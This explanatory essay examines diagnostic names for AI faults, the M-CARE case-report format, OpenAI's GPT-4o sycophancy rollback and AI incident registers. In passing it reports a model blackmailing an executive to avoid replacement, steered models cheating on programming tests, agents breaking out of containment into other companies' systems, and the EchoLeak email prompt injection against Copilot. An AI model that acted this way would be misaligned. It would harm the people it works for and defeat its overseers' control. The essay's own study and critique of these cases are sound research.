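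The Assistant and the network can be hard to separate. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but risky to attribute them to the network. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's side of a conversation instead of the Assistant's. The user was about to report the result of a coin toss. Heads meant that the Assistant would get a problem about dice, and tails that it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variants of the test, the network before its later training usually gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. The experiment can't show whether the network has acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's preferences have leaked into the user's text.

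Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a similar account in 2023, describing a chatbot as playing a role. On this account, one can say that it "lies" or "wants to survive" as one would of a character in a play, without attributing a wish to the network. Their best-known example is the game of twenty questions. A person who claims to have thought of an object has normally chosen one, but a model may not have. If someone regenerates its final answer several times, it can name different objects that all fit its earlier replies.

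On this account, a clinician may say that a chatbot acts paranoid but not that it has paranoia. The distinction affects how the behaviour is explained, but a model playing a blackmailer can still harm someone by sending a real email.

### Emotion-like patterns inside a model

Researchers can check whether a psychological word corresponds to anything inside the network. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions named in a word list. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion. To check that the patterns did not just reflect emotional vocabulary, they wrote messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. As the dose became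 life-threatening, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

They then looked at the scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to replace it. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The rate rose when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and fell when they strengthened the "calm" one. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

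Because the researchers changed the patterns directly, the results show that the patterns influence behaviour. The effects differed between emotions, so they can't come merely from disturbing the network. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more on programming tasks, but its written reasoning sometimes remained calm and methodical. An examiner who read only the transcript in those cases would have missed the desperation, so the word "desperate" added information that a description of the text would lack.

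The study supports calling a momentary state "desperate", but not diagnosing an illness. The patterns change from moment to moment with the text, whereas human depression lasts weeks or longer. Anthropic also says the findings don't show whether models feel anything.

Borrowing an explanation can also suggest a treatment. Anthropic thinks training a model not to associate failed software tests with desperation could reduce cheating. The experiments make this plausible but did not test it. A developer could also let the model report that a task is impossible, which doesn't require a theory of emotion.

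### How borrowed names can mislead

A name can imply a cause that nobody has established. Headlines have called AI systems psychopaths, and *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) uses the comparison to examine moral and criminal responsibility. Nerantzi argues that psychopaths and AI systems both lack emotions such as guilt and compassion, but for different reasons. Psychopaths are conscious people who could in principle have these emotions, whereas AI systems lack them because, as far as anyone can show, they can't feel at all. A borrowed name could describe behaviour and leave the cause open, as the categories in DSM-III did. But doctors and patients can still treat such a label as a cause, and a definition alone is unlikely to prevent the same mistake with models.

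Human categories can also hide faults that have no human counterpart. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer training a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray a well-informed character who lies. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character is lying, so a clinician who diagnosed dishonesty would be trying to correct a motive that doesn't exist.

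Anthropic replies that comparing models with people helps us notice how they differ. Watson and Hessami also include faults specific to machines. But only two of their 32 disorders concern tools and interfaces, although agents do much of their damage through tools. A classification that starts from human illness may have too few categories for faults involving tools.

Some critics worry that diagnosing a model excuses the company that made it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. Bryson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem*, accuses Anthropic of trying to create something it owns but is not responsible for, which would give it the money and power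 without the liability. Bryson holds that only humans can be responsible, and that software cannot be if people can copy it perfectly and delete it at no cost.

Bryson criticises the idea that models deserve moral consideration, not the use of diagnostic names, and the motive attributed to Anthropic in the post is inferred rather than documented. Still, a company could use a diagnosis the same way, to present a dangerous product as an unlucky patient.

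A diagnosis can also make the company's role clearer, as when OpenAI traced its models' goblins to a reward it had designed. When Anthropic added the psychological term "motivated reasoning" to its diagnosis of its models' break-ins, it took on more of the responsibility, because it accepted that models it had trained had a fault. Whether a diagnosis excuses a company therefore depends less on the name than on whether the clinician identifies the decisions that produced the fault.

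Words for illness may also make people think that a model suffers, or that a model without a diagnosis is sane. Watson and Hessami call their terms analogies but also describe "artificial sanity" as a goal. Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because a network that portrays a mistreated character might also portray that character's resentment and sabotage its developer.

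Disclaimers may not prevent such misunderstandings. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coined the word "glosslighting" for giving a familiar word a narrow technical definition while benefiting from its ordinary meaning. A writer can do this without intending to deceive anyone, and can point to the definition if someone objects. One of the paper's examples is Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which requires only that a model can describe some aspect of its internal state.

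Naming a chatbot's fault after an illness carries a greater risk of confusion than the term "computer virus" does. Defenders could point out that nobody thinks a virus makes a computer feel ill, but chatbots, unlike viruses, hold conversations with people and sometimes describe feelings of their own.

People who have the illnesses may also object to the names. Nerantzi describes the image of a psychopathic AI as combining fear of heartless psychopaths with fear of evil machines. Watson and Hessami have a category called Obsessive-Computational Disorder, a pun on obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes people real distress. If the public often meets such terms in stories about dangerous software, prejudice against patients could grow. This harm is plausible, though not demonstrated, and it is easy to avoid. Names for ordinary failings, such as flattery and overconfidence, cover many of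 the same faults and aren't associated with any group of patients.

### Whether the wording changes trust or blame

Several of these objections hold only if describing AI in human terms changes how readers think about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, warns that companies might evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agents", but adds that controlled and long-term studies are still needed. Experiments so far have mostly found small effects or none.

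Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether describing a product in human terms affects trust in it, using 954 participants. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems, and wrote two descriptions of each, one in human terms and one without them. Each participant saw one product of a pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms, and chose which to trust. They chose the one described in human terms about 51% of the time, which is not a statistically significant preference.

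People tended to prefer the human terms for recommendation systems and personal assistants, but for drones they preferred the plain version in one of the two studies. The average could therefore hide effects that depend on the product. Participants also had to choose one product even if they trusted neither, so the experiment measured relative trust.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) also measured blame in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot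 giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including all three rankings of responsibility. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, which was about whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence still favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI system's.

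As a check that a short text could change anyone's mind, another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of users' and developers' responsibility changed little or not at all. The experiment could therefore detect changes of opinion about AI in general, but the check does not show that it could detect a shift of blame.

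*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which one party asked for money and the other decided independently to hack into banks to get it. Participants put more blame on whoever did the hacking, whether it was the human or the AI. This is a reason to take the critics' worry seriously, because a sentence such as "the model deceived its users" presents the model as the one who acts. But the experiment varied what each party did, so it does not show whether describing the same act differently would change who gets blamed.

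None of the three studies was designed to compare a clinical name with a plain one for the same fault. A researcher could give people two versions of an incident report, one describing the fault as "confabulation" and the other as "invented sources", and ask who should pay for the damage. Until then, the claim that clinical names shift blame is untested, as is the claim that they improve understanding.

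### Plainer names and when to borrow

A clinician who avoids naming a fault after a human illness can choose from several other kinds of name. The table shows each kind applied to a chatbot that cites sources that don't exist.

| Kind of name | Example | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from medicine | confabulation | easy to remember, and may suggest further predictions | may imply the wrong cause, or an experience |
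| Operational, describing what happens | cites sources that do not exist | anyone can check it against a transcript | groups together cases with different causes |
| Engineering fault | training reward for guessing | points to a correction | impossible to use until someone knows the cause |
| Numbered code | B-014 | implies nothing | means nothing without a list of definitions |

Giving each fault a code instead of a name would make clinicians rely on the written definition. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote a similar argument from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to name it "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. But people need a name they can say in a meeting, and medical classifications give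 each condition both a code and a name.

Bender and Inie would describe what people use a system to do, and ask what it is "good for" rather than "good at". Someone following this approach might warn lawyers not to use a certain chatbot to find precedents. This warning is useful to lawyers and keeps attention on people's decisions. A clinician also needs a name for the fault itself, to compare it between products with different uses.

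An operational name is the best default, because clinicians can use it before they know the cause and add the engineering fault once they find it. A term borrowed from human illness is worth adding to the operational name if tests on models have confirmed a prediction based on the human comparison about the fault's cause, how it develops or how to correct it. The term should also make clear whether the fault belongs to the model or to a person.

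### Three disputed names

"Hallucination" does badly by this standard. In medicine it means perceiving something that isn't there, and LaCroix and colleagues object that a language model doesn't perceive anything. It produces false citations the same way it produces true ones, by generating likely text. They cite a headline reporting a claim that AI models "hallucinate less than humans". The claim could be true or false if it compares how often each gets facts wrong, but it makes no sense if "hallucinate" has its medical meaning.

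"Hallucination" has no settled technical meaning. The definitions collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) include non-factual statements, unpredictable outputs and confident responses that the training data do not justify. A model that repeats a false statement found throughout its training data is hallucinating by a definition based on facts, but arguably not by one based on the training data. Two laboratories using different definitions could therefore publish very different hallucination rates for the same model.

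"Confabulation", the term Watson and Hessami prefer, is a better metaphor than "hallucination". In neurology, it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false accounts without intending to deceive anyone. The term suits a chatbot's fluent inventions without wrongly implying that the chatbot perceives or lies. But it still suggests a damaged memory, whereas a model may guess because its training rewarded guessing. "Invented sources" is clearer than either term. Since "hallucination" is probably too common to abolish, a clinician who uses it should at least state which definition applies.

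"Motivated reasoning" is a better label. It names an ordinary human failing rather than an illness, and it implies a testable prediction that correcting the model's factual mistakes may not be enough to stop the behaviour. The AI Security Institute's replays of the Mythos 5 attack fit that prediction.

In people, however, motivated reasoning often protects self-esteem or loyalty to a group, and the replays show no evidence of either. A careful clinician would use the term only for what the evidence supports, which is judgement that changes in favour of whatever lets the model continue. An operational name such as "task-favouring judgement" would describe the same behaviour with less risk of suggesting a hidden desire, though fewer people would understand it at once.

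"AI psychosis" is a poor name for a model fault because it usually describes a person. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the phrase is not a clinical diagnosis and refers to people who develop delusions or whose existing delusions get worse. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) also uses it for harm to users. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a search of the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The condition was rare overall and most common among people in their first episode of psychosis. Researchers can use medical records to count affected patients, but not to measure how often a chatbot encourages a delusion.

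The term "AI psychosis" is doubtful even for human patients. *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* (O'Toole, 2025), a post to a linguistics mailing list, quotes a *Wired* article in which James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, called "psychosis" a misnomer and preferred "AI delusional disorder". That term is narrower, because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. Bryson uses "AI psychosis" differently, applying it to Anthropic for believing or saying that its models should receive moral consideration.

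If clinicians also used "AI psychosis" for a model that produces bizarre statements, a report of a case could be about a patient, a company or a machine. For a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user's delusion, "reinforces delusions" is a clearer label and leaves the user's diagnosis to the psychiatrist.

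## Writing a case report about a model

Other investigators can do little with a label such as "reinforces delusions" unless they know what the clinician saw. Doctors share such details in case reports, which describe the symptoms, tests, diagnosis, treatment and outcome of one patient or a few. Jeong's M-CARE adapts this format for AI models.

### What case reports did for medicine

CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), a report from the American public health agency, described five young gay men in Los Angeles with a lung infection that normally affects only people with severely weakened immune systems. None had an apparent reason for such a weakness, and two had died. Their doctors noted that the men did not know one another, and that all five had signs of cytomegalovirus infection and used inhalant drugs. The doctors also noted that they had tested the immune cells of only three.

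These were the first published cases of AIDS. CDC then wrote a case definition so that doctors elsewhere could recognise and count similar patients, and the counts soon showed that the syndrome was new and spreading. By the end of 1982, the pattern of cases strongly suggested transmission through sex and blood. Officials issued advice on both routes 21 months after the first report, before researchers published the identification of the virus. Cytomegalovirus and inhalants turned out not to be the cause, but the first report was still accurate because the doctors had listed them as observations rather than conclusions.

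Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, explain that a case report can't establish a cause or show how common a condition is, because it covers only patients who have the condition. Authors also prefer to publish successes. In one study of 435 dental case reports, 99.1% described a good outcome.

*Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature* (Richason, Paulson and colleagues, 2009) examined 85 case reports of treatments. Only two mentioned how many other patients had received the same treatment, and 27% discussed another explanation for the patient's recovery. One report described a patient whose hiccups stopped after a Heimlich manoeuvre, but did not include how many other people with hiccups the doctors had tried it on.

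*The CARE guidelines* (Gagnier, Kienle and colleagues, 2013) address such omissions with a 13-item checklist, which 27 participants helped develop by consensus. The checklist includes a timeline, the other diagnoses the doctor considered, the outcome, any adverse events, the patient's perspective and informed consent. The guidelines cover the quality of the information, not judgements about causes.

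According to *The reporting requirements of case reports*, only five of 50 leading journals for case reports required authors to follow the checklist, and 76% gave no guidelines for such reports. *The Current Status of Quality of Reporting in Acupuncture Treatment Case Reports* compares 93 Korean reports with the checklist. All gave the patient's demographic details, but only 12.9% gave diagnostic reasoning that included other diagnoses. Rival explanations seem to be among the easiest things to leave out, so a format for AI models should make it obvious when they are missing.

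### The thirteen sections of M-CARE

Like CARE, M-CARE has 13 parts, and most of them correspond to something in the medical checklist.

| M-CARE section | What the clinician records | Nearest item in CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | model, version, provider, instructions and means of access | patient information |
| 2. Presenting concern | what someone noticed, without interpretation | main symptoms |
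| 3. Clinical summary | the events in order | timeline |
| 4. Observation context | setting, duration, method and level of evidence | none |
| 5. Model history | earlier cases in the same model or family | medical history |
| 6. Examination findings | evidence about the weights, behaviour, instructions and causal mechanism | clinical findings |
| 7. Diagnostic formulation | name of the condition and its criteria | diagnostic assessment |
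| 8. Differential diagnosis | other possible explanations | other diagnoses considered |
| 9. Axis assessment | ratings on four axes | none |
| 10. Treatment considerations | possible corrections | treatment given |
| 11. Model perspective | the model's own account | patient perspective |
| 12. Prognosis | expected course | prognostic characteristics |
| 13. Follow-up plan | the next observations or experiments | follow-up and outcomes |

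The examination section is well designed because a clinician without access to the weights has to leave that part visibly empty. Sections 10 and 13 cover possible corrections and future plans, but the format has no section for what happened after someone applied a correction, which is a serious gap.

The patient's perspective is item 12 of *The CARE guidelines checklist*, although Jeong writes that the model's perspective has no counterpart in CARE. Nissen and Wynn complain that CARE places the patient's perspective after the discussion, where it cannot influence the conclusions. M-CARE places the model's perspective after the diagnosis. That order seems right for models, because their descriptions of themselves often fail to predict their behaviour.

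The four axes in section 9 separate the possible sources of a behaviour:

- **Core** is what the model does by default.
- **Shell** is what its instructions tell it to do.
- **Shell-Core Alignment** is whether the instructions reinforce the default, oppose it or have no bearing on it.
- **Context** covers memory, earlier conversation, hardware and the task.

Jeong modelled the axes on DSM-III, in which psychiatrists assessed a patient's mental disorder, personality, physical illness, stress and level of functioning separately. The American Psychiatric Association dropped this system from DSM-5 in 2013. Jeong keeps it because AI diagnosis is at an earlier stage, and a compulsory structure should stop clinicians from simplifying too soon. This is reasonable, since a clinician who has to rate the Shell must at least look for the system prompt. But the alignment rating depends on the ratings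 for Core and Shell, so an error in either will distort it.

M-CARE also grades the evidence for each case:

- **Level 1** (eight cases) is a model's own account, an unverified report or an uncontrolled observation.
- **Level 2** (eleven cases) is structured observation with partial controls.
- **Level 3** (one case) is a controlled experiment that changes one thing, which the same group has repeated.
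- **Level 4** (no cases) is a controlled experiment that a different group has repeated.

These grades let a reader discount a weak case without working out how the data arose. But they apply to the observation rather than the diagnosis. A good experiment can establish that instructions changed a model's behaviour without showing that the change was a disorder.

### The twenty cases

All eight field cases come from Hazel_OC, an agent that published analyses of itself on a social platform called Moltbook for about 30 days. Jeong acknowledges that it is unclear how accurate these reports are and how far a human helped to design them. Hazel_OC gave precise-looking figures, reporting that it agreed to 94% of requests but carried out 31%, and that its calibration, the match between its confidence and the facts, had a half-life of 4.7 turns. The half-life figure appears in two cases with different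 names, so one self-reported measurement supports two conditions.

The evidence for the one successful treatment, telling the agent to ask questions, is also weak, because the ten days without rework that followed could have been luck. Over 30 days, Hazel_OC misread about 35 of its 76 ambiguous instructions (46%), and about seven of those mistakes (21%) led to rework. At that rate, two or three incidents would be expected in ten days, and if they occurred independently, about one ten-day period in ten would have none.

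Seven of the Level 2 cases come from laboratory experiments in which several things changed at once. In one of them, the Muzzle Effect, a small model talked about governance in 16.8% of its utterances, and in 15.7% when it had to play a merchant. Jeong values the case for the principle that an instruction can suppress one behaviour while encouraging another, but this slight drop in talk about governance harms nobody.

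The other four Level 2 cases come from published sources. Jeong counts these as external validation by researchers with no connection to M-CARE, but one is the case report from Jeong's own *Model Medicine*. Two Claude agents helped design the research and analyse the data, although many of the models under study were Claude models. Jeong discloses both the agents' role and the reliance on one research group. An outside group would still need to examine some of the same models to show how much the findings depend on who examines the models.

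### The experiment with competitive instructions

The only Level 3 case is the game in which competitive instructions reduced cooperation between two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 95% to about 20%. If both players cooperate in a round, each gets three points, and if both betray, each gets one. A player who betrays a cooperator gets five points and the cooperator gets none. After each round there is an 85% chance of another, so a match lasts between six and seven rounds on average.

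Jeong used two instructions, an aggressive one to win first and a defensive one never to lose, and neither mentioned betrayal. The drop in cooperation is too large to be chance, even with only ten matches per condition.

It is less clear which instruction mattered, because both changed at once and no matches used a neutral instruction for comparison. In ten more games, Haiku with the aggressive instruction played Claude Sonnet with no instructions. They betrayed each other in 56 rounds and cooperated in 46, although Sonnet never betrayed first. A player can therefore betray often just by retaliating, so the defensive instruction may have contributed little.

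Jeong calls the result iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment, because the two copies earned a combined two points a round when they betrayed each other, compared with six when they cooperated. But the aggressive copy was instructed to win, and it won six matches out of ten instead of one. The instruction worked by the operator's standard, and nobody outside the game lost anything.

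Obeying an instruction is not in itself a disorder. In this experiment, the model departs only from how it behaves without instructions, and operators write system prompts to change that behaviour. The model would have a disorder only if it regularly broke a rule that operators cannot override, and the same is true of the chatbot that an operator told never to contradict customers.

Jeong's collection also includes a Haiku model that hardly responds to instructions, so it could resist helpful ones as well as harmful ones. Without a standard for how far a model should obey, almost any response to an instruction could be written up as a case.

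### An index that depends on its scale

Jeong repeated the comparison in four other games and gave each an index from 0 (the instructions change nothing) to 1 (they reverse the behaviour). Avalon is a game of hidden traitors who sabotage quests, and Codenames is a game of word clues. The table leaves out poker, whose index of 0.65 is based on an average of several measures. The relative change is the difference divided by the value without instructions.

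| Game | Measure | Without instructions | With instructions | Difference | Published index | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | cooperation rate | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Avalon | time of first sabotage, as a fraction of the game | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Codenames | share of clues linking three or more words | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
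| Chess | share of draws | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Avalon and Codenames have the same difference but very different indices. Chess has a slightly larger difference but the lowest index. Jeong marks these three values as "rescaled" but gives no formula. The index for Avalon equals the relative change, but the same calculation would give chess 0.43, slightly above Codenames, instead of a negligible 0.10.

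Jeong warns against reading much into the distances between the values but calls their order robust. However, the order of Avalon, Codenames and chess comes from the rescaling. Jeong explains the order by three factors: how many moves a player can choose from, how much the model already knows about the game, and how directly the instruction applies to the next move. Jeong added the third to explain why poker scored higher than Avalon despite offering more moves. With five games, three factors and an unexplained scale, almost any order could be made to fit. Jeong published the original figures as well as the index, so readers can at least check this.

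### GPT-4o's flattery as a case report

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The case is a good test of the format because OpenAI published two accounts of it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short explanation for users, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers training and testing in more detail. The table sorts their contents into M-CARE's sections.

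| M-CARE section | What OpenAI published | What outsiders cannot fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, with the update of 25 April 2025 | an exact version name and the full system prompt |
| Presenting concern | flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions | the transcripts and the number of complaints |
| Clinical summary | release on 24 and 25 April, new system prompt late on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | very little |
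| Observation context | two days of monitoring early use and feedback | how often the model flattered users |
| Model history | five major updates to personality and helpfulness since May 2024 | the rate of flattery after each update |
| Examination findings | routine tests mostly looked good, but some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | the test results and any measurement of flattery |
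| Diagnostic formulation | "sycophantic" | a threshold that separates it from politeness |
| Differential diagnosis | several training changes that may have combined | results with each change left out |
| Axis assessment | a fault introduced by training | whether the system prompt made it better or worse |
| Treatment considerations | a new system prompt, then the previous version of the model | the separate effect of each |
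| Model perspective | nothing | the model's answers about its behaviour at the time |
| Prognosis | "more balanced" answers from the earlier version | how much that version still flattered |
| Follow-up plan | tests for sycophancy before launches, and trials with volunteers | the results |

The differential diagnosis changed within a week. An OpenAI employee first blamed the system prompt, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), a blogger who writes about language models. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, OpenAI listed several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no training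 run that left out one of the changes.

The second account also helps explain why the tests missed the fault. Before launch, OpenAI tries an update on a small number of users and checks measures that include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model learns to flatter because people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a test based on those ratings will make the fault look like an improvement.

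The missing system prompt matters too. Willison published leaked excerpts in which the old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. An old instruction could still make a new fault worse. Running the updated model with and without the phrase would show whether it did, but only OpenAI could run that test.

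Jeong reports the case more confidently than this evidence allows. Jeong treats miscalibrated feedback as the established mechanism and says the model's behaviour conflicted with instructions that called for honesty. The leaked phrase suggests that the instructions may have reinforced the flattery instead. Jeong also writes that GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before the update, but the problem may have begun earlier. OpenAI published no rate of sycophancy from before the update, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

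Some of the missing facts may be in OpenAI's files. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy in June 2026, though they do not have to publish any records they obtain.

### The minimum for a useful report

A short report can be more useful than a complete set of 13 sections if it contains the facts that another investigator needs to check it. At a minimum, these are:

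- **The exact version** of the model, with the dates of the observations.
- **The full instructions**, including the system prompt, tools and any stored memory.
- **The number of runs**, including those in which nothing went wrong.
- **The rate of the behaviour** in a stated situation, and in another version or model for comparison.
- **The rival causes** that the investigator tested, how they tested them, and which ones remain possible.
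- **The effect of the correction** on the same measure, with any side effects.

OpenAI's account of the goblins, published a year after the GPT-4o case, comes much closer to this. It includes most of the Nerdy prompt, comparisons of the reward scores, and a chart showing that mentions of goblins fell after the company retired the personality. It also gives users a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins, so anyone can compare Codex's behaviour with and without it. If OpenAI had done the same for the GPT-4o prompt, outsiders could have tested its effect before the rollback.

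### Private conversations, dangerous details and retired models

A full transcript is the best evidence, but it may contain a user's most private conversations. Gagnier and colleagues regard informed consent as an ethical duty, but M-CARE has no section for it. In a case about a chatbot, consent should come from the user. Removing names is often not enough, since the details of a conversation about a delusion or a divorce can identify someone. If the user refuses or nobody can reach them, a clinician could write a fictional conversation, check that it produces the behaviour at a similar rate, and publish it labelled as a reconstruction.

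Some instructions are too dangerous to publish because they would help an attacker as much as an investigator. For example, a report on a string of gibberish that makes a model comply with harmful requests could describe the kind of string, the number of runs and how often the model complied. The developer and a few vetted investigators could receive the string itself. Other readers would have to trust those investigators, so the report should state who has repeated the test.

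Developers also withdraw models. The April update to GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for less than a week, and users could not collect new conversations with it after that. A clinician who expects a model to be withdrawn should run the important replays first and keep the transcripts. The report should also state whether the developer has kept the weights and who may use them. The GPT-4o case can reach Level 4 only if OpenAI kept the withdrawn version and lets an outside group run it.

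## Incident databases and reporting duties

A case report lets other investigators check one diagnosis, while a register of many reports shows whether a fault is new, whether it is spreading and which models share it. The CDC's counts of AIDS cases revealed an epidemic that no single hospital could have recognised. Nobody yet runs such a register for faults in model behaviour. The existing public registers rely mostly on press reports, and AI companies keep most other records to themselves.

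### What a register needs

A register must define what belongs in it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definitions, which distinguish incidents from hazards. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident.

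A hazard may be a circumstance rather than a single event, so a persistent fault can count as one. For example, a model that keeps affirming users' delusions is a hazard even before anyone is harmed.

The register also needs a rule about who must report what, and when. Otherwise it will contain only what people happened to notice and chose to report. People who report need protection too, since an engineer who describes a fault may expose their employer to lawsuits and lose their job.

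Finally, a register needs a denominator, the number of runs or conversations in which the fault could have occurred. The AI Security Institute gave one for its July tests, in which models acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. Many registers give only the number of incidents. Without a denominator, a chatbot with 40 complaints from a million conversations looks worse than one with 10 complaints from 10,000, although the second chatbot's complaint rate is 25 times as high.

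### Registers built from the news

The AI Incident Database is meant to index "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by AI systems in use. Its editors collect news reports and combine those about the same event into one numbered incident. The numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), one of the editors. The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 101 between August and October 2025.

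Some of the new entries came from a review of older reports, and the batch included a cluster of Kosovo cases that the editors had collected together, so the increase does not mean that AI caused 50% more harm. TIME similarly attributes part of the database's growth since 2022 to increased media attention.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because it is automated. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share can fall while more people are harmed if coverage of new products and investment grows faster. Dividing incidents by the number of people using AI would give a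 better measure.

Automatic labelling can also confuse an article with the event behind it. The summary of one entry, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. The case is labelled a hazard, and the stated reason is that the article described no actual harm. The software seems to have classified an article about future dangers rather than the break-ins that prompted it, so anyone counting incidents would miss the break-ins.

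MIT's tracker classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps. The 2026 *World Disasters Report* used the tracker's results.

The OECD has also published a voluntary common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, points out that the framework does not explain how to establish the facts in a report.

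Journalists tend to report harms with a victim, a date and a culprit, so a slow behavioural fault seldom seems newsworthy. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists deepfake scams, data exposures, disinformation campaigns and dangers to young chatbot users among the cases from late 2025. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures one user in 10,000 about a dangerous dose of medicine. Among a million users, that is 100 people, each in a private conversation, and few of them will know that the chatbot was wrong. A journalist might hear of one case and treat it as a freak error. GPT-4o's flattery made the news after an update suddenly made it worse, but a model that became slightly more flattering each month might never do so.

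*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts media coverage into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of it. A clinician who saw fewer reports of a fault could not tell whether developers had corrected it or journalists had lost interest.

### What a record of an agent incident should hold

Even a complete collection of news reports would rarely reveal causes. The AI Incident Database attributes one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues point out that, with more information, an investigator could check whether the instructions given to human raters had led to biased feedback. A developer could not tell from the database's label whether those instructions needed rewriting.

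Their framework adapts methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation, which trace an accident through a chain of causes. For AI agents they propose three kinds:

- **System factors** are already present before the agent starts work, such as training data, a system prompt or the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task and surroundings, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with malicious instructions.
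- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out the choice.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to classify observable flaws, without assuming that agents think as people do. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code or misunderstand what a subscription is. The two mistakes could look the same to a customer but would need different fixes.

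Investigators need evidence to decide between such explanations, but much of it is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in the report from what developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | a redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing private | all inputs and outputs of the model and other components, including written reasoning, with times |
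| The system | exact versions, links to public documentation and settings such as the degree of randomness | details of training and tests, and a log of changes between versions |
| Tools | each tool's name and version, and what it lets the agent do | what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors and how the agent gained access |

*EchoLeak*, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, shows why the private evidence matters. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public notices do not establish whether the model mistook the instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish the two, though it may be incomplete.

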